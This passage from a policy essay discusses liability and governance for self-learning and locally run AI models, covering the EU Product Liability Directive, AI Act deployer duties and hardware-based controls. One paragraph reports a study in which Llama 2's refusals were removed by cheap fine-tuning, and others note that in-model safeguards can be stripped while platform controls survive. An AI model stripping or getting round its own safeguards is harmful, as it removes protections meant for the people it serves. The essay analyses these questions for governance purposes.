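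The EU's new Product Liability Directive partly addresses this question for physical products and software. It covers products put on sale or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, a summary chart, says a manufacturer may avoid liability for defects that arose after the sale. This defence fails if the cause was software, an update, a missing update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control.

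The maker of the fall detectors wrote the training program and can repair it, so a court would probably find that the maker controlled what the program did to an adapter. The maker would have a better defence if a wearer had replaced the program.

Under the Directive's text on EUR-Lex, product-safety rules determine what counts as a "substantial modification" where they set a threshold. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. DataGuidance, a legal information service, explains that continuous learning can be such a modification, in which case the product counts as newly made available. A manufacturer that had foreseen the nightly changes in its risk assessment could argue that they were not substantial, but would then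 find it harder to claim that the learning was outside its control.

### When a user runs an open model

Some devices have no maker who could be held responsible for them. A person might download an open model, train it on their own movements and use it at home as a fall detector. *AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025) argues that technical safeguards fail for such local AI because the user controls the code. It also argues that the rules written for AI companies fail because they rely on an identifiable organisation to control access to the model and monitor its use.

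The technical part of this argument is well supported. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers retrained Llama 2, an open model, with 100 examples. After an hour on one consumer graphics card, the model complied with nearly all the unsafe requests it had previously refused. Withdrawing a harmful model doesn't solve the problem. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, removed one trained on hateful forum posts, but copies remained available elsewhere. Licences that forbid harmful uses are also weak, because developers usually enforce them by cutting off access to their servers, which a downloaded copy doesn't need.

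These examples show what a determined user can do, but not how many people do it. The legal argument is also too broad. Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the AI Act's definition of a deployer, which excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A person with a home-made fall detector is exempt, but a care home that used the same model for its residents would be a deployer.

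A care home that built its own detector from an open model might also be a provider, with a provider's duties. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* includes any organisation that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, even free of charge. Authorities might not know about the detector, but if they found it, they could hold the care home responsible.

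### Regulating use, governing hardware or leaving private use alone

Wilf-Townsend sees a strong case for holding users responsible if they deliberately modify a model to do something illegal. An authority can often judge such conduct without opening the device. For example, it could compare what different clients paid to find out whether the insurance agent discriminated. But some offenders will be hard to find, and others will have too little money to pay damages, so the threat of liability may not deter them. Liability for deliberate misuse also does not cover an agent whose model changed by accident.

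Laws can also apply to companies that adapt open models for others. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes work by Williams and colleagues, who call these companies an essential part of governance but would begin with voluntary guidance and duties for the original developers. Rules for such companies could cover the insurance software company, but not someone who adapts a model for personal use.

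Ansari cites Gomes's argument that restricting open models without also governing hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. Ansari also reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or control how people run models, and finds that the technology underlying 15 of them is already in commercial use. Controls in the platform that runs a model can survive fine-tuning that can remove controls inside the model.

Ansari's ratings of the methods are weak evidence for home devices because they draw on four commercial vendors, and Ansari treats consumer hardware as a gap in coverage. A cloud company can refuse to serve a customer, but no company has that control over someone running a model on a home computer. Chip makers could build processors that run only approved models, but this would not affect chips already in use. It would also prevent a doctor from adapting a private model to confidential patient records,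 and an approved model could still be bad at detecting falls.

*AI Goes Off the Grid* comes closest to accepting that nobody will audit private use. To check how people use local models, authorities would have to monitor their personal computers, which the paper considers impractical and a violation of rights. It proposes optional safety software that users can configure or switch off. A therapist could use it to block answers that might harm vulnerable patients, and any user could use it to check whether someone else had tampered with a model.

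Such software could help the owner of a home-made fall detector, who has good reason to want it to work and could run a public set of test recordings overnight. It would not stop people who remove safeguards on purpose. Goemans and colleagues recommend strengthening society's resilience to harm alongside the governance of models, companies and cloud services. Greater resilience could reduce the damage from misuse that nobody prevents. Leaving private use alone is easier to defend for a fall detector, whose failures mainly hurt the person who built it, than for a model that its owner has retrained to write malware.
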